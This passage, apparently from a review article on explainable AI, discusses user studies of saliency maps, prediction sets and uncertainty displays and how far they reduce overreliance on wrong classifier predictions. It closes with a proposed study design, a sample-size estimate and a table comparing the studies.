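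Bad explanations also seem to hurt more than good ones help, at least for beginners. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

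HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* quotes Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, as saying that people with the least medical knowledge are the most likely to be misled when the model is wrong. Results from crowd workers may therefore overstate the risk for specialists. But expertise is not enough by itself, since the five experts in the egRUE study still agreed with 40 percent of the wrong predictions.

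### Showing several labels

The simplest way to show which classes are competing is to list them. A conformal prediction set is a list of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent of the time. The list might have one species for an easy picture and six for a hard one. A prediction set resembles a deliberative explanation without the image regions.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that such a list may be better than a single label with a confidence value at conveying that several answers fit the picture. But it points out that the best way to use the list is not well defined. For example, a list with Cardinal and Summer Tanager looks the same whether their probabilities are 0.90 and 0.06 or 0.50 and 0.46. Someone who knows birds may still use the list well, but a beginner can only guess which entry to choose.

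*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies when a system should show a person its list of labels and when it should let them answer without it. It reuses an earlier experiment in which people sorted noisy pictures into 16 classes. For each picture, 16 people each saw a list of a different length, from one label to all 16, and other people answered without one.

This design is clever because it includes its own controls. A list with one label is an ordinary prediction, and a list with all 16 gives no information. Its weakness is that only one person saw each combination of picture and list length, so comparing lengths requires combining results from many pictures. The same approach would work for insecurities. One group could see the competing pair of classes, and another could see the pair with its region. Any difference between the groups would show what the region adds, which no study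 has measured.

### Why ratings of trust are not enough

Many studies ask people what they think of a display instead of measuring what they do with it. Kayser and colleagues did both, and found that the written explanations, which participants liked best, led to the most overreliance. The written explanations had an average rank of 1.85 out of four, and the heatmaps, which participants liked least, had 3.11. Participants also judged the system with heatmaps to be 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced all the suggestions.

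*The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students' Perspectives* (Toh, Cai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 131 medical students in Singapore and China about AI for cancer screening. The students found the AI more usable with explanations and uncertainty estimates, but the results also suggested that the explanations should be more clinically relevant and the uncertainty should be put in context. Because the study is about perceptions, it doesn't establish that the students would make better decisions.

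Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether trust is deserved in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*. They showed 196 people accuracy figures, either alone or with a picture that marked a whole dataset of digits as certain or uncertain. People in the second group also saw examples and rated two classifiers with the same accuracy. One classifier was uncertain about badly written digits, as it should be, and the other did the opposite. A useful display should make people trust the first classifier more.

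Such a difference is hard to interpret for two reasons. The classifiers also differed in how many digits they marked as uncertain, so people might prefer the one that looks more certain overall. The group given only accuracy figures never rated this pair, so the comparison has no control. Even a clear preference would apply to a classifier as a whole, and a person can trust the better classifier and still accept its wrong answers.

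Bhusal and colleagues had 65 graduate students rate heatmaps from ordinary and robustly trained networks, partly by how strongly they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Strong agreement is good only if the classification is right, so a higher average rating could mean either better judgement or more overreliance. Not telling the students which network had produced each map was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't solve this problem.

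Ratings are still useful for measuring the effort and time a display takes. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of clinicians in breast cancer care, measured mental load as well as trust and diagnostic performance, and concludes that designers have to balance transparency against the demands on the user. Kayser and colleagues found that a decision took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heatmap and 43.1 with a heatmap and text. The extra seven seconds for a heatmap and text add up to almost an hour over 500 X-rays, which would be worth it only if accuracy improved.

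### A sound study design

A study that could show whether an uncertainty map improves decisions needs five things:

1. A group that sees the prediction and the uncertainty score without a map. Otherwise, the benefit of the map may just be the benefit of the score.
2. A group that sees a random map. Any map might make people look at the picture more carefully or trust the system more. The random map should mark part of the object and not the background.
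3. Confident errors among the cases, and also uncertain predictions that are right. The results for each kind of case should appear separately.
4. People's final decisions as the main result, with stated trust as an addition. The study should report how often people followed right predictions and how often they followed wrong ones.
5. Enough participants to detect a difference that would matter in practice.

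When a test compares a real saliency map with a random one, the random map has to match the real one in size and style. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether saliency maps lined up with the objects in pictures. Their answers depended on whether the map was drawn as a solid mask, contour lines or a continuous heatmap. People also accepted maps that covered too much more readily than maps that covered too little, so a large random map could seem more convincing than a small accurate one.

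The number of participants follows from the size of the difference. Suppose people agree with 40 percent of wrong predictions when they see only the score, and a useful map would reduce this to 30 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7\big]}{(0.4-0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

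independent responses to wrong predictions. If each person judges ten wrong predictions, that would be 36 people. But answers from the same person resemble one another. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as large, or about 67 people per group and 200 for all three groups. The egRUE study had 30 such responses from five people. Where specialists are scarce, showing every display to every participant on different pictures, as Kayser and colleagues did, reduces the number needed.

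No study described here meets all five requirements. The table covers the studies that measured more than ratings and whose designs are known in enough detail.

| Study | Explains uncertainty | Score-only control | Random control | Confident errors reported separately | Accuracy of people's own decisions | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecurities, recognition | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Not given |
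| Warbler teaching | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not given |
| CLUE, tables | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 40 |
| CLUE, digits | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 10 |
| Structured attention graphs | No | No | No | No | No | 100 |
| egRUE | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | 5 |
| Kayser and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes | 85 |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1,200 |

The egRUE study is marked "partly" because the same experts saw the score first and the map second. It is the only study that separated confident errors from other cases. The bee study comes closest in its controls and number of participants, but it tested explanations of predictions rather than uncertainty. Repeating it with an uncertainty map, a random map and a separate count of confident errors would fill most of the gaps in the table.
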